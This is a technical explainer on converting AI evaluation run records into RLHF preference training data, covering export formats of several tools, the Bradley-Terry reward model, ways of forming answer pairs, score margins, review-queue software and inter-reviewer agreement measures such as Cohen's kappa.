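# Human feedback pipelines that turn evaluation results into RLHF training data

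## What an evaluation run records and what RLHF training needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In an evaluation, a program sends a model a fixed set of prompts, collects the answers and attaches a verdict to each one (a score, a label or a pass/fail decision). The verdict comes from a grader, which may be an answer key, a test program, a person or a second language model.

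An evaluation run leaves behind prompts, answers and judgements of those answers, and RLHF starts from the same kinds of material. Many teams turn the records of a run into a list of items, have people check some of them, and train the model on the result. How well this works depends on what the run saved and what the training method can use, which match less closely than this short description suggests.

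### What is in a run bundle

A "run bundle" is the set of files from one evaluation run, kept together, containing its prompts, answers, traces, verdicts and version data. The term is a description, not the name of a standard. A trace is the step-by-step record of how an answer was produced, including any calls to outside tools. Every evaluation tool lays out these files differently, and two documented formats show the range.

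AgentV, a command-line tool for testing AI agents, writes a folder for each run. AgentV's *Running Evaluations* describes the main file as an index with one line per test case. Each line includes an entry for each grader, with the grader's name and type, a score such as 0.9, a verdict such as "pass", the individual assertions behind the verdict, and the time the grading took. According to AgentV's *Human Review Checkpoint*, the same folder holds an optional trace and a feedback file that a human reviewer writes after the run. The feedback file must name the run, the reviewer and the time. It can also hold an entry for each test case, with one of four verdicts (acceptable, needs improvement, incorrect, flaky), free-form notes, and comments on particular graders.

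Solace, whose Agent Mesh is a platform for running AI agents, produces a table instead. In the format that Solace's *Reading Results* sets out, there is one row per example and trial, where a trial is one attempt at the example. Side by side, the two formats look like this:

| Part of the bundle | Run folder (AgentV) | Results table (CSV export, Solace) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | separate input file | `input_prompt` |
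| Expected answer | test and grader files saved with the run | `expected_response` |
| Answer | separate answer file | `agent_response` |
| Trace | `trace.otlp.json`, optional | event log, which the user fetches separately |
| Verdicts | one entry per grader in `index.jsonl` | one `score_` and one `passed_` column per evaluator |
| Repeats | attempt number | `trial_index` |
| Version data | run, target and variant | versions of attached files, no column for the model |
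| Human review | `feedback.json` | no column |

If an agent reaches a tool that requires a login and the test run has no credentials for it, the trial stops without an answer and its score is left blank in the table. Solace warns that these blanks are missing measurements, not zeroes. The field that classifies the failure is in the JSON results but not in the CSV export. A team that built training data from the CSV file and filled the blanks with zeroes would penalize the model for the missing credentials.

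The feedback file also has problems, mostly because AgentV designed it for a different use. In the documented workflow, the reviewer's notes guide changes to prompts, graders and test cases, and no step changes the model's weights. A verdict can therefore be about the test rather than the answer. "Needs improvement" covers both weak output and weak test coverage, and in one documented example the reviewer notes that the test lacks multi-document queries. "Flaky" describes variation across several runs, so it doesn't apply to any single answer. "Acceptable" is also ambiguous. AgentV defines it to mean that the behaviour and the automated score are both satisfactory, but its own example gives it to a correct answer that a grader had marked down to 0.72 for its phrasing. The documented fields for each case include a test identifier but no attempt number, so if a test ran three times, the verdict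 alone doesn't show which answer the reviewer was judging.

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records version data most fully. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log of a run has fields for the model, the generation settings, the task version, the dataset, the software package versions and the code revision, including whether the code had uncommitted changes. For every test item, or "sample", it keeps the input, the target answer, the full message history, the output, the scores and the events during the run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, when somebody changes a score, the log keeps the original value and can store the author of the change and the reason. When the author is recorded, a training team can separate human labels from machine labels.

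There seems to be no common standard for handing a run bundle over to training. The nearest is a standard for reporting results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the output formats of the main evaluation frameworks as mutually incompatible and proposes what it calls the first shared schema, with an optional companion file for individual prompts, outputs and scores. The schema is meant to make results easier to compare. LLaMA 65B, for example, has two published scores on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, because of differences in the evaluation software. The schema only partly supports human preference judgements, which RLHF depends on. The existing records in its database also omit settings needed to reproduce a run. Averaged over 31 reporting formats, only 23% of rows give the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between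 attempts and is needed to generate a second answer to an old prompt under the original conditions.

Some exports drop even more. AgentV's *Results* documents a "projection bundle" for passing results to outside tools. By default, the bundle omits the prompt text, the final output and the tool arguments. This is a sensible privacy measure for a dashboard, but training needs that content, so the user has to request it explicitly.

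### RLHF in three steps

The best-known early version of the method is InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, still presents InstructGPT's three-stage pipeline as the standard one.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train a pretrained model to imitate those answers. This teaches the model to follow instructions, but good demonstrations are expensive. For qualities such as tone or politeness, there is also no single correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

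In the second step, a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, which makes a preference pair. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Asked who the South African president was, the older model Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't record whether that was because of the correct name or the careful manner.

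The developers then train a reward model on many such pairs. Usually this is a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the reward r. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labellers' actual choices more probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of each choice. If the labeller chose the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the correction to the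 rewards is larger.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, as would −4 and −5. As Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data can't determine the absolute level of the reward. A reward of 2.0 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt. In an evaluation, by contrast, a score of 0.72 may be a pass and 0.68 a fail.

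In the third step, policy optimisation, the reward model takes the labeller's place. The policy (the model in training) generates answers to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective has a brake built into it:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The second term measures how far the answers of the policy π have drifted from those of a reference model π_ref, typically the model from the first step, and τ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like. Without it, the policy can learn to produce answers that score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Newer methods change the mechanics. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate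 reward model, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores several answers to a prompt against one another.

RLHF is now one of several methods used at this stage of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version dated September 2026) treats it as one component of "post-training", the full set of techniques that make a pretrained model useful. Other components include instruction fine-tuning, which is the first step above, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct final answer in mathematics. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

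A run bundle can contain results from both sides of that division. If a grader is an answer key or a test program, a team can use it directly as a verifiable reward. The policy produces new answers and the program checks them, without any preference pairs. The hardest verdicts to convert are those that no program can settle, on helpfulness, tone or the quality of an explanation.

Many evaluations already rely on a judge model for these verdicts, and training can do the same. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge replaces the human labeller and the rest of the procedure stays the same. When a pipeline turns a judge's verdicts into preference pairs, the human feedback comes from people reviewing them. Without that review, the pipeline is doing RLAIF, even if it is called RLHF.

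### From measuring a model to changing it

An evaluation that runs each prompt once records one answer and an absolute score for each. Preference training needs at least two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. A 0.9 on an easy question and a 0.72 on a hard one can't be turned into a preference, because the answers are to different prompts.

Repeated attempts do help, and both Solace's trials and Inspect's "epochs" provide them. Evaluators run repeats to see how consistent a model is, since, as Solace notes, an average hides this. An example that passes two trials out of three has the same average as one that scores 0.67 every time. A team can pair the first example's passing and failing answers for training, but the second example's answers all score the same, so someone would have to read them to choose between them.

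A team with only one answer per prompt in each run can pair answers from two runs on the same test set, such as runs of an old and a new version of the model. The online edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists two main difficulties with preference data today, which are the cost and complexity of collecting them and the need to collect them on answers from the model in training ("on-policy" data). Answers from last month's version show mistakes that the current model may no longer make, and they don't show its new ones. An evaluation log therefore quickly becomes less useful as training data, although it remains a good record of what the old version could do. The results table should record which model version produced each answer, because without that a team can't easily tell how old the answers are.

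A run bundle may also hold five verdicts on the same answer, and they may disagree. In one of AgentV's examples, the code passes its tests and a judge gives it 0.9 for quality, but the reviewer finds a race condition (a timing bug) that the tests miss and dead code that should have lowered its score. An evaluation report can include all of these verdicts, but a preference pair records only one winner, so someone must decide which verdict to use and how large a difference in score counts as a preference.

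A careful engineer can solve most of these format problems, but the difference in purpose is harder to overcome. An evaluation holds the test fixed and measures how the results change when the model changes. If one verdict in 500 is wrong, the pass rate is off by 0.2 percentage points, and hardly anyone will care. If that same verdict goes into a preference pair, it may train the model to prefer the worse answer. Each training item is meant to alter the model's behaviour, so a wrong one can do harm even when the average is about right.

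Training a model on evaluation examples makes its later results on those examples harder to interpret. Solace suggests using evaluations to decide whether to upgrade software. A team runs the same experiment on the old and new versions and upgrades only if, for example, the pass rates are within two percentage points of each other. This check works because nobody has fitted the new version to the test examples. Once a team trains on them, a higher pass rate may mean that the model has improved or only that it has learned those questions, and the team can't tell which from the run bundle. Teams therefore usually keep a held-out set of test examples that they don't use for training.

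## How a run bundle becomes a feedback queue

A feedback queue is an ordered list of items waiting for a human label or for use in training. To build one from a run bundle, a team cleans the records, groups the answers into pairs, decides which pairs people should see, and writes down where everything came from. The order of these steps matters because reviewers' time is expensive, and a step done too late can waste it.

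In an invented example, a team runs 400 prompts against one version of its model and collects four answers to each. A judge scores every answer from 1 to 10. The run bundle holds 1,600 records.

### Cleaning the records

The team first checks that all 1,600 answers came from the same model version and that the same judge scored them using the same rubric (the written scoring criteria). If somebody changed the rubric halfway through the run, an 8 from before the change and a 6 from after it may describe equally good answers, and the two-point gap would later look like a preference. The team also checks the full prompts, because two records with the same question can have different system messages, tool descriptions or earlier conversation turns.

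An export may also be missing text. Datadog, a monitoring company whose software includes review queues, lets users export reviewed records as a CSV. According to Datadog's *Annotation Queues*, the input and output columns hold summaries, and users fetch the full data through a separate interface and join it on an ID. Annotated traces are kept for at least 90 days, but unannotated ones are deleted at the end of the customer's normal retention period. A team that decides in autumn to train on its spring runs may therefore find that the traces are gone.

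The team then deletes duplicates, because a second copy of the same prompt and answer adds no information and gives that item extra weight in training. Different answers to the same prompt should stay, because pairs are built from them. Queue software catches only some duplicates. OpenObserve's *LLM Annotations and Datasets*, the documentation for another monitoring tool, describes a queue that rejects any trace already in it. The queue checks the trace's reference, so identical text logged under two references would get through.

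Runs built from real conversations may contain names, addresses and account numbers. The team should remove these before reviewers see the text and before a model can memorise it. If the team replaces names with placeholders, it should do so in the prompt and in every answer. Otherwise one answer in a pair may contain a name and the other a placeholder, and the model could learn from that difference.

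The team then removes the reserved test items, which it needs later to measure the trained model. In the invented example, removing the 80 reserved prompts leaves 320 prompts and 1,280 answers. The exclusion should cover every answer to a reserved prompt and any close paraphrase of the prompt. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) applied a simple version of this rule when training a family of Japanese language models, as described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. Where a dataset served for both training and evaluation, they trained only on its training split and tested only on its test split. But *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models, flags one model whose preference data contained 94 of the 511 opening turns in the validation set, or 18%.

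### Getting a second answer

Many run bundles hold only one answer per prompt, so the team has to sample more before it can form pairs. The new answers need scores from the same judge and rubric as the original. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.0.

More samples raise the chance that at least one answer is good, but each costs money to generate and score. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which five samples per prompt were enough for significant gains. *BEACON* (2025) varies the number by prompt, starting with three samples and generating at most 16.

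Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested how many answers to sample per prompt. They trained two small open models in rounds. In each round, the model answered a set of prompts, GPT-4o rated those answers alongside its own reference answer, and pairs with a large enough rating gap went into a DPO-style update. They then measured a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to GPT-4o's, corrected for length. Going from one sample per prompt to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 percentage points. One sample was workable only because it could always be paired with GPT-4o's answer. Each setting was trained only once, and GPT-4o was also the final judge, so differences of a point or two don't mean much.

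### Four ways to form a pair

The usual method pairs the best answer to a prompt with the worst. If the four answers to one prompt score 9, 7, 6 and 4, the 9 becomes the chosen answer, the 4 becomes the rejected one, and the other two go unused. In the invented example, this gives 320 pairs, one for each remaining prompt.

When several answers share the top or bottom score, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues pick one chosen answer at random from the top group and up to two rejected answers from the bottom group. *BEACON* drops a prompt if all 16 of its answers score the same.

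Pairing the best answer with the worst takes little work, and because both come from the model in training, the pair shows a mistake the model actually makes. A very bad rejected answer isn't necessarily more useful, though. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, and cites experiments in which a random rejected answer worked about as well as the worst one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends taking the chosen answer from all the samples but the rejected answer from only five of them, so that a large sample doesn't produce an extremely bad one.

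Rejected answers can be far worse than chosen ones, as in the preference data for the open model family Apertus. Its developers drew the candidate answers from models of very unequal ability. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that, across 245,898 pairs, 96.7% of the rejected answers scored below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, while 86.5% of the chosen ones scored 4.9 or more. Hardly any of those labels can be in doubt, but a capable model may never write answers as bad as the rejected ones, in which case it learns little from being trained to avoid them.

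The method also depends on the model producing at least one correct answer to each prompt. If all four answers contain the same factual error, the pair ranks one wrong answer above another. Somebody then has to supply a correct answer for these prompts, which are often the ones a team most wants to fix.

One option is to pair the failed answer with a human correction, which several review tools collect. The *Review Queues* documentation for MLflow, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, distinguishes "feedback" questions about how good an output was from "expectation" questions about what it should have been. The *Annotation Queues* documentation for Langfuse, an open-source monitoring tool, describes a field for corrected outputs. If the reviewer changes only what was wrong, the pair is very informative because the two answers differ mainly in the fault.

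However, writing a correction takes much longer than picking the better answer. Some entries stored as corrections are also unsuitable as the chosen answer in a preference pair. An "expected output" may be just a fact that a test program looks for, and in Datadog's datasets it can be a set of labels, such as a note that the answer isn't harmful. A model trained to prefer such entries would learn to write fragments. MLflow and Langfuse describe their correction features but don't report any tests of preference pairs made from corrections.

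A machine can write the correction instead. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation software, groups similar failures into clusters and has a judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a fix for each cluster. The company's *LLM Eval vs RLHF Feedback Loops in 2026* recommends pairing an example of the failure with that fix, and calls these pairs the company's most valuable source of preference data, but gives no measurements. Unless somebody reads the fix, the pipeline relies entirely on the judge to have written it correctly. If the fix contains an invented citation, training will reward that citation along with the rest of the chosen answer.

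Experiments by Tsai and colleagues give some indirect evidence about using answers from outside the model. Removing GPT-4o's reference answers from the pool lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points compared with the full procedure. Keeping them but accepting only pairs in which the reference answer had won lowered it by a similar amount. Outside answers therefore seem to help, as long as pairs in which they lose are also accepted. The comparison is loose because these were complete answers from a stronger model, not repairs of particular failures, but the results are still a reason to score a fix against the original before marking it as chosen.

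### Pairing answers to different prompts

The fourth method takes a high-scoring answer to one prompt as chosen and a low-scoring answer to another prompt as rejected. Teams that work from production logs may be tempted to use it because most prompts in those logs occur once and have one answer. Future AGI suggests a version in which both answers come from the same "prompt class".

The trouble is that a score depends partly on the question. Suppose that the reward for an answer y to a prompt x has two parts:

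r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x)

Here q is how good the answer is for that prompt, and b is an offset shared by all answers to the prompt, for instance because the question is easy. When both answers have the same prompt, the offset cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = q(x, y1) − q(x, y2)

With two prompts it doesn't:

r(x1, y1) − r(x2, y2) = q(x1, y1) − q(x2, y2) + b(x1) − b(x2)

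For example, suppose an easy geography question has an offset of 2 and a hard tax question has an offset of −1. A sloppy answer to the geography question has q = 0, and a careful answer to the tax question has q = 1. Their rewards are 2 and 0, so the formula gives the sloppy answer a σ(2), or 88%, chance of being preferred.

Preference training with the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a label reflects which answer is better, but in this pair it mostly reflects which question was easier. A reward model can fit many such pairs by learning to give short geography questions high rewards, without learning anything about answers. That is useless in policy optimisation, because the policy has to answer whatever prompt it is given.

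Ordinary preference data can't correct the offsets either, because it leaves them undetermined, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also points out. *Poolwise* describes the effect of giving every answer to one prompt the same bonus. Comparisons within the prompt and the choice of its best answer stay the same. But if someone keeps the top-scoring fraction of answers from all prompts together, the bonus changes which answers are kept. Picking high and low scorers from a log that mixes prompts has the same weakness.

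Pairing answers to different prompts causes a further problem in DPO, which uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that the logarithm of this ratio includes a normalising term that depends on the prompt, and that the terms for the chosen and rejected answers cancel because both answers share a prompt. If the prompts differ, the terms stay in the loss. The usual file format also has only one prompt field, so a script that writes such a pair into it will put the rejected answer under the chosen answer's prompt, and the model can then tell the two answers apart by topic alone.

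*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no theoretical reason for the general rule of comparing only answers to the same prompt, and argues that comparisons across prompts can produce better labels. Two answers by one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so they are hard to rank. In one of the paper's calculations, an annotator labels only about 67% of such pairs correctly. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so the annotator makes fewer mistakes.

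Another test used 40,000 simulated labels per setting, on two datasets and six base models. Each reward model had to pick the best of 500 answers to a test prompt. Reward models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts did better than those trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

The result holds under conditions that a run bundle rarely meets. In the simulation, an existing reward model replaced the annotators, and its scores were treated as the truth for every prompt. This put all the scores on a common scale, which a judge's 9 on a geography question and 6 on a tax question may not share. Sun and colleagues also paired answers at random and gave the reward model each answer with its own prompt. Their experiments don't cover DPO or the deliberate matching of high scorers with low scorers. The advantage was largest when the two same-prompt answers were of similar quality,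 and it shrank when those pairs matched the highest scorer out of ten with the lowest. A team that can sample more answers per prompt gets most of the benefit by pairing the best with the worst, without having to assume that scores are comparable across prompts.

### Margins and routing

If an automated judge gives the same answer a 7 on one occasion and an 8 on another, a one-point difference between two answers may be noise rather than a preference. Teams therefore set a score margin, the smallest gap at which they accept the judge's choice.

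Liu, Kawahara and colleagues required a gap between the two answers in a pair of at least 2 points on a 10-point helpfulness scale, and at least 1 point on a 5-point safety scale. The best answer also had to score above 6 for helpfulness or above 3 for safety, which removes prompts that the model answered badly every time. They dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write longer answers. These filters left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of their two models. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a margin with checks on each answer. The chosen answer must be basically correct, the rejected one must have definite flaws, and no answer may appear in more than two pairs.

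There is little evidence on how large the margin should be. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) kept the ranking of the answers to each prompt but spread their scores evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. Training on the spread-out scores recovered the correct order more often, especially when data was scarce. But that experiment didn't test the effect of discarding pairs, which a margin filter does. When Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum gap from 1 to 5, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate changed by no more than 2.4 points. They didn't run a version without a filter, so their results don't show whether filtering helps at all.

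Discarding narrow pairs can also remove useful comparisons. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by a language model. In one of the widest-margin pairs, the rejected answer calls a pen and a book animals. In one of the narrowest, both answers score 7.0. A machine label based on equal scores is arbitrary, but a person may see a difference between the answers that the scores don't reflect.

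In the invented example, the team sends its narrow pairs to people instead of deleting them. Of the 320 pairs, 110 fall below the margin, including any with a gap of zero. The other 210 have a clear machine winner. The team also sends people a random 21 of these to check the judge, and the remaining 189 keep their machine label. People see 131 pairs, or 41% of the total. If the team had left the reserved prompts in until the end, people would have labelled about 33 more pairs unnecessarily.

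Checking 21 pairs is better than checking none, but the sample is small. Even if the reviewers agree with the judge on all 21, as many as 27 of the 210 labels could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. A team that wants firmer assurance has to send more of the clear pairs to people.

Reviewers work through the 131 pairs in order of priority. OpenObserve ranks traces by how many scoring criteria they fail, so a trace that fails on both accuracy and tone comes before one that fails on tone alone. Some teams rank items by how much several reward models disagree about them. Pairs could also be ranked by the average score of a prompt's answers, which *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* uses to measure how hard the prompt is for the model. A very low average suggests that even the best answer is poor and that the prompt needs a written correction. Whatever the ranking, the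 21 random pairs shouldn't go last, because if reviewers run out of time before reaching them, nobody will have checked the machine labels.

### The record that goes to training

A trainer needs only three pieces of text, the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The team needs more, because it may have to find and remove a group of bad labels months later. The fields that record where an item came from are its provenance. For one pair from the invented example, the record could look like this:

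| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source run | run 12, prompt 87, attempts 1 and 3 | finding the traces |
| Model version | assistant 4.2, temperature 1.0 | telling how old the answers are |
| Judge version | judge 2.1 | removing labels by a faulty judge |
| Rubric version | helpfulness 5 | keeping old and new scores apart |
| Scores | 9 and 4 | applying a different margin later |
| Label source | machine | separating human from machine labels |
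| Route | above margin, not drawn for checking | estimating the judge's error rate |

Suppose the team later discovers that judge 2.1 gave high marks to answers with invented citations. If every record includes the judge version, the team can find the affected pairs and have people relabel them, instead of having to discard the whole dataset or train on the mistakes. When a reviewer overturns a machine label, the record should keep both verdicts, as Inspect's logs do with edited scores.

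Some software handles part of this. OpenObserve ties each queue to a specific version of its rubric, creates a new version whenever someone edits a dataset item, and records whether the item came from a trace, a review, a manual entry or an imported file. The training file that Future AGI describes has fields for the prompt, the two answers, the scores, the failure cluster and the source. The list doesn't include model, judge or rubric versions, so a team that follows it would have to add them.

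### What current review tools do

Queue software has made it much easier to show traces to people. Most of it is for building test sets and calibrating judges, and users have to turn the results into preference data themselves.

| Tool | How traces enter the queue | What the reviewer adds | Documented use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | selection in the interface, or code | answers to set questions, expected output | evaluation, judge alignment, test datasets |
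| Langfuse | selection in the interface, or API | scores, comments, corrected output | comparing a judge with people and calibrating it |
| Datadog | selection, API or automatic rules | labels, pass/fail, reasons | test datasets, checks on a judge, CSV export |
| OpenObserve | ranked list of problem traces, or API | scores against a fixed rubric | test datasets |

Datadog has the most developed routing. A user can write a rule that sends, for example, 2% of the traces that failed an evaluation to a queue. The maximum rate is 5%, and the rule pauses when the queue holds 1,000 records. At the maximum rate, 20,000 matching traces would fill the queue. Rules apply only to new traces, so a team with an old run bundle has to select its traces by hand or add them through the API.

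MLflow's queues are newer and still labeled experimental. They save each answer on the trace with the reviewer's name, so evaluation needs no separate export step. Once one reviewer finishes a trace, it leaves the queue for everyone, which saves time but usually means each trace gets only one opinion.

In all four tools, the reviewer judges one trace (or one session) at a time. To get preference pairs, the user has to write a script that groups traces by prompt, fetches the full text, applies the pairing rule and the margin, and writes the file. The script also has to account for how the tool merges several reviewers' labels. When Datadog builds a dataset from individual annotations, a tied yes/no vote becomes "true", so if two reviewers disagree about whether an answer is correct, the dataset marks it as correct. For labels with several categories, Datadog keeps only the options that every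 reviewer chose, so a single dissenter can leave the field empty. The individual votes stay in the metadata, and a training script should read either those or the approved final scores.

Future AGI is unusual in publishing a recipe for the whole route. It is the advice of a company that sells the labelling software, and it comes without experimental results:

1. Collect production traces along with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
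2. Score every trace with a set of rubrics.
3. Form pairs, either from high and low scorers in the same class of prompt or from failures and machine-written fixes.
4. Have two or three people label a sample of 500 to 1,000 pairs, and measure how well they agree.
5. Export the pairs and train with DPO or RLHF, holding back 10% for testing.
6. Score the new model with the same rubrics and release it only if it improves without losing ground on safety.

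The company also sensibly advises teams to try better prompts and retrieval first, because those changes are easier to undo, and it rightly insists on checking a judge against human labels before relying on it. But the six steps don't include removing duplicates or personal data, and the first option in step 3 has the problem of differing prompts.

Step 4 can't work as written. It tells teams to discard pairs with a kappa below 0.5, review those between 0.5 and 0.7, and train on those above 0.7. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

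kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Both quantities are averages over many items, so a team can't calculate a meaningful kappa for a single pair. It could calculate kappa for a batch, such as all the pairs on one topic, and hold back batches with low agreement. To sort individual pairs, it would need a simpler rule, such as keeping only those on which all three annotators chose the same answer.

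## How human reviewers check queued items

In the invented example, 131 pairs of answers reach human reviewers. Having one person pick the better answer in each pair takes the least work, but the team can't tell how reliable those labels are, and it may never notice faults in the prompts, the reference answers or the scoring criteria. A more careful team repeats a cycle of labelling, comparing and correcting as it learns more about its data.

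### One validation cycle

The review cycle starts with written criteria. Pydantic's *Human Review*, the documentation for the monitoring tool Logfire, advises reviewers to first agree on one sentence that defines a good result, such as that the answer solves the customer's problem and makes nothing up. For preference pairs, the criteria also have to cover cases where both answers pass or both fail.

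Writing the criteria down can expose a wrong rubric. If the judge's rubric rewards thoroughness but customers want short answers, the judge will have applied the wrong standard consistently to all 1,280 answers, and a script that only collects the scores can't detect this. Model-written rubrics need particular care. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test on 1,147 hard comparisons in which judges became 27% more accurate on average when human rubrics replaced model-written ones. In another cited test, simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

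Next, a first reviewer labels each pair without seeing the judge's scores. The reviewer needs the full prompt, any documents the model could use, and the two answers in random order, because a reviewer would soon notice if the answer the judge scored higher always came first. Besides "A" and "B", the reviewer should be able to choose a tie, missing context or a faulty item. For example, if a prompt reads "And what about the other one?" and the export has dropped the earlier turns, a judge may still score both answers, but a reviewer can report that the question can't be answered without those turns.

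A second reviewer then labels the same pairs under the same conditions, without seeing the first reviewer's choices. Comparing their labels catches mistakes and shows where the criteria can be read in two ways. A third person, the adjudicator, examines the pairs they disagree on. If the reviewers agree on 80% of the 131 pairs, about 26 go to adjudication.

The adjudicator has to decide which answer should win and find out why the reviewers disagreed. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop. One answer gives 14 days and the other gives 30. The reference answer is 30, so the judge marked the 14-day answer wrong. One reviewer checked the shop's current policy and chose 14 days, while the other relied on the reference and chose 30. The adjudicator finds that the shop shortened the period in spring and nobody updated the reference answer, which led the judge to mark a correct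 answer wrong.

Besides changing that label, the team corrects the reference answer and adds a rule to both the criteria and the judge's prompt that current policy overrides the reference. It then searches for other affected pairs. If 12 of the 320 pairs concern return periods, and seven of those 12 have machine labels that nobody has checked, all 12 need new labels. The team should also test the revised judge on human labels that weren't used to rewrite the prompt, since a prompt can fit a few known cases and still fail on new ones.

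### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa is the version of kappa for two reviewers. Suppose both reviewers label 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Reviewer 2 chose A | Reviewer 2 chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 chose A | 45 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1 chose B | 10 | 35 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each reviewer chose A 55 times and B 45 times. If they had picked at random at those rates, both would have chosen A in 0.55 × 0.55 of cases and B in 0.45 × 0.45:

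chance agreement = 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505

kappa = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.60

The reviewers achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers mark 100 single answers as pass or fail. They both pass 78, both fail 2, and disagree on the other 20, with each reviewer passing 10 that the other fails. Observed agreement is again 0.80, but each reviewer passes 88 answers, so chance agreement is about 0.79 and kappa is only 0.05. The reviewers agree mainly because they both pass most answers, and they rarely agree on which answers are bad.

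Models that check other people's labels can also miss most of the errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested them on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is meant to be grammatical. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. On a related French benchmark, they found 38–46%. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check feedback on 366 buggy programs. Most accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the faulty feedback. A model that accepts nearly everything is a poor replacement for a human second reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

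Kappa applies only to sets of items, so measuring disagreement about a single pair takes more votes on that pair. Even five votes give only a rough estimate. If opinion is evenly divided, five reviewers will be unanimous about 6% of the time. If 80% of people would choose A, five reviewers will split 3–2 about a quarter of the time.

A shared MLflow queue drops an item once one reviewer has finished it, so by default a team can't measure agreement between reviewers. Databricks' *Collect structured human feedback with review queues*, which covers the hosted version, describes a possible workaround in which a user flags the same items to several people, who each get them in a personal queue. The team should then check that reviewers can't see each other's answers, because the software writes those answers onto the trace. It should also export the old labels before any relabelling, because a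 reviewer's edited answer replaces their earlier one.

Agreement between a judge and people is easy to misread. *PrivacyBench* (2025) gave a judge and one human reviewer the same strict rule for deciding whether a conversation had leaked a secret, and their decisions matched in 93 of 100 conversations. The paper calls this agreement with a human consensus, although it used only one reviewer, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree. The mismatches were more informative because they showed that the judge sometimes flagged partial disclosures that the rule said to ignore. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge agreed with people more closely than they agreed with one another. The paper suggests that this is because the judge was compared with the average of three people's scores, which smooths out individual quirks. A fairer test compares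 the judge with each reviewer separately.

Low agreement can also come from a careless reviewer. An expert could check some of that reviewer's labels, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that on three of four public preference datasets this would take roughly 100 to 500 items per reviewer. Many pairs in those datasets are so close that careful and careless reviewers give similar-looking labels. The paper instead proposes showing reviewers some items twice. If a reviewer pays attention to a share η of items and guesses on the rest, the chance of giving the same label twice is:

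P(same label) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

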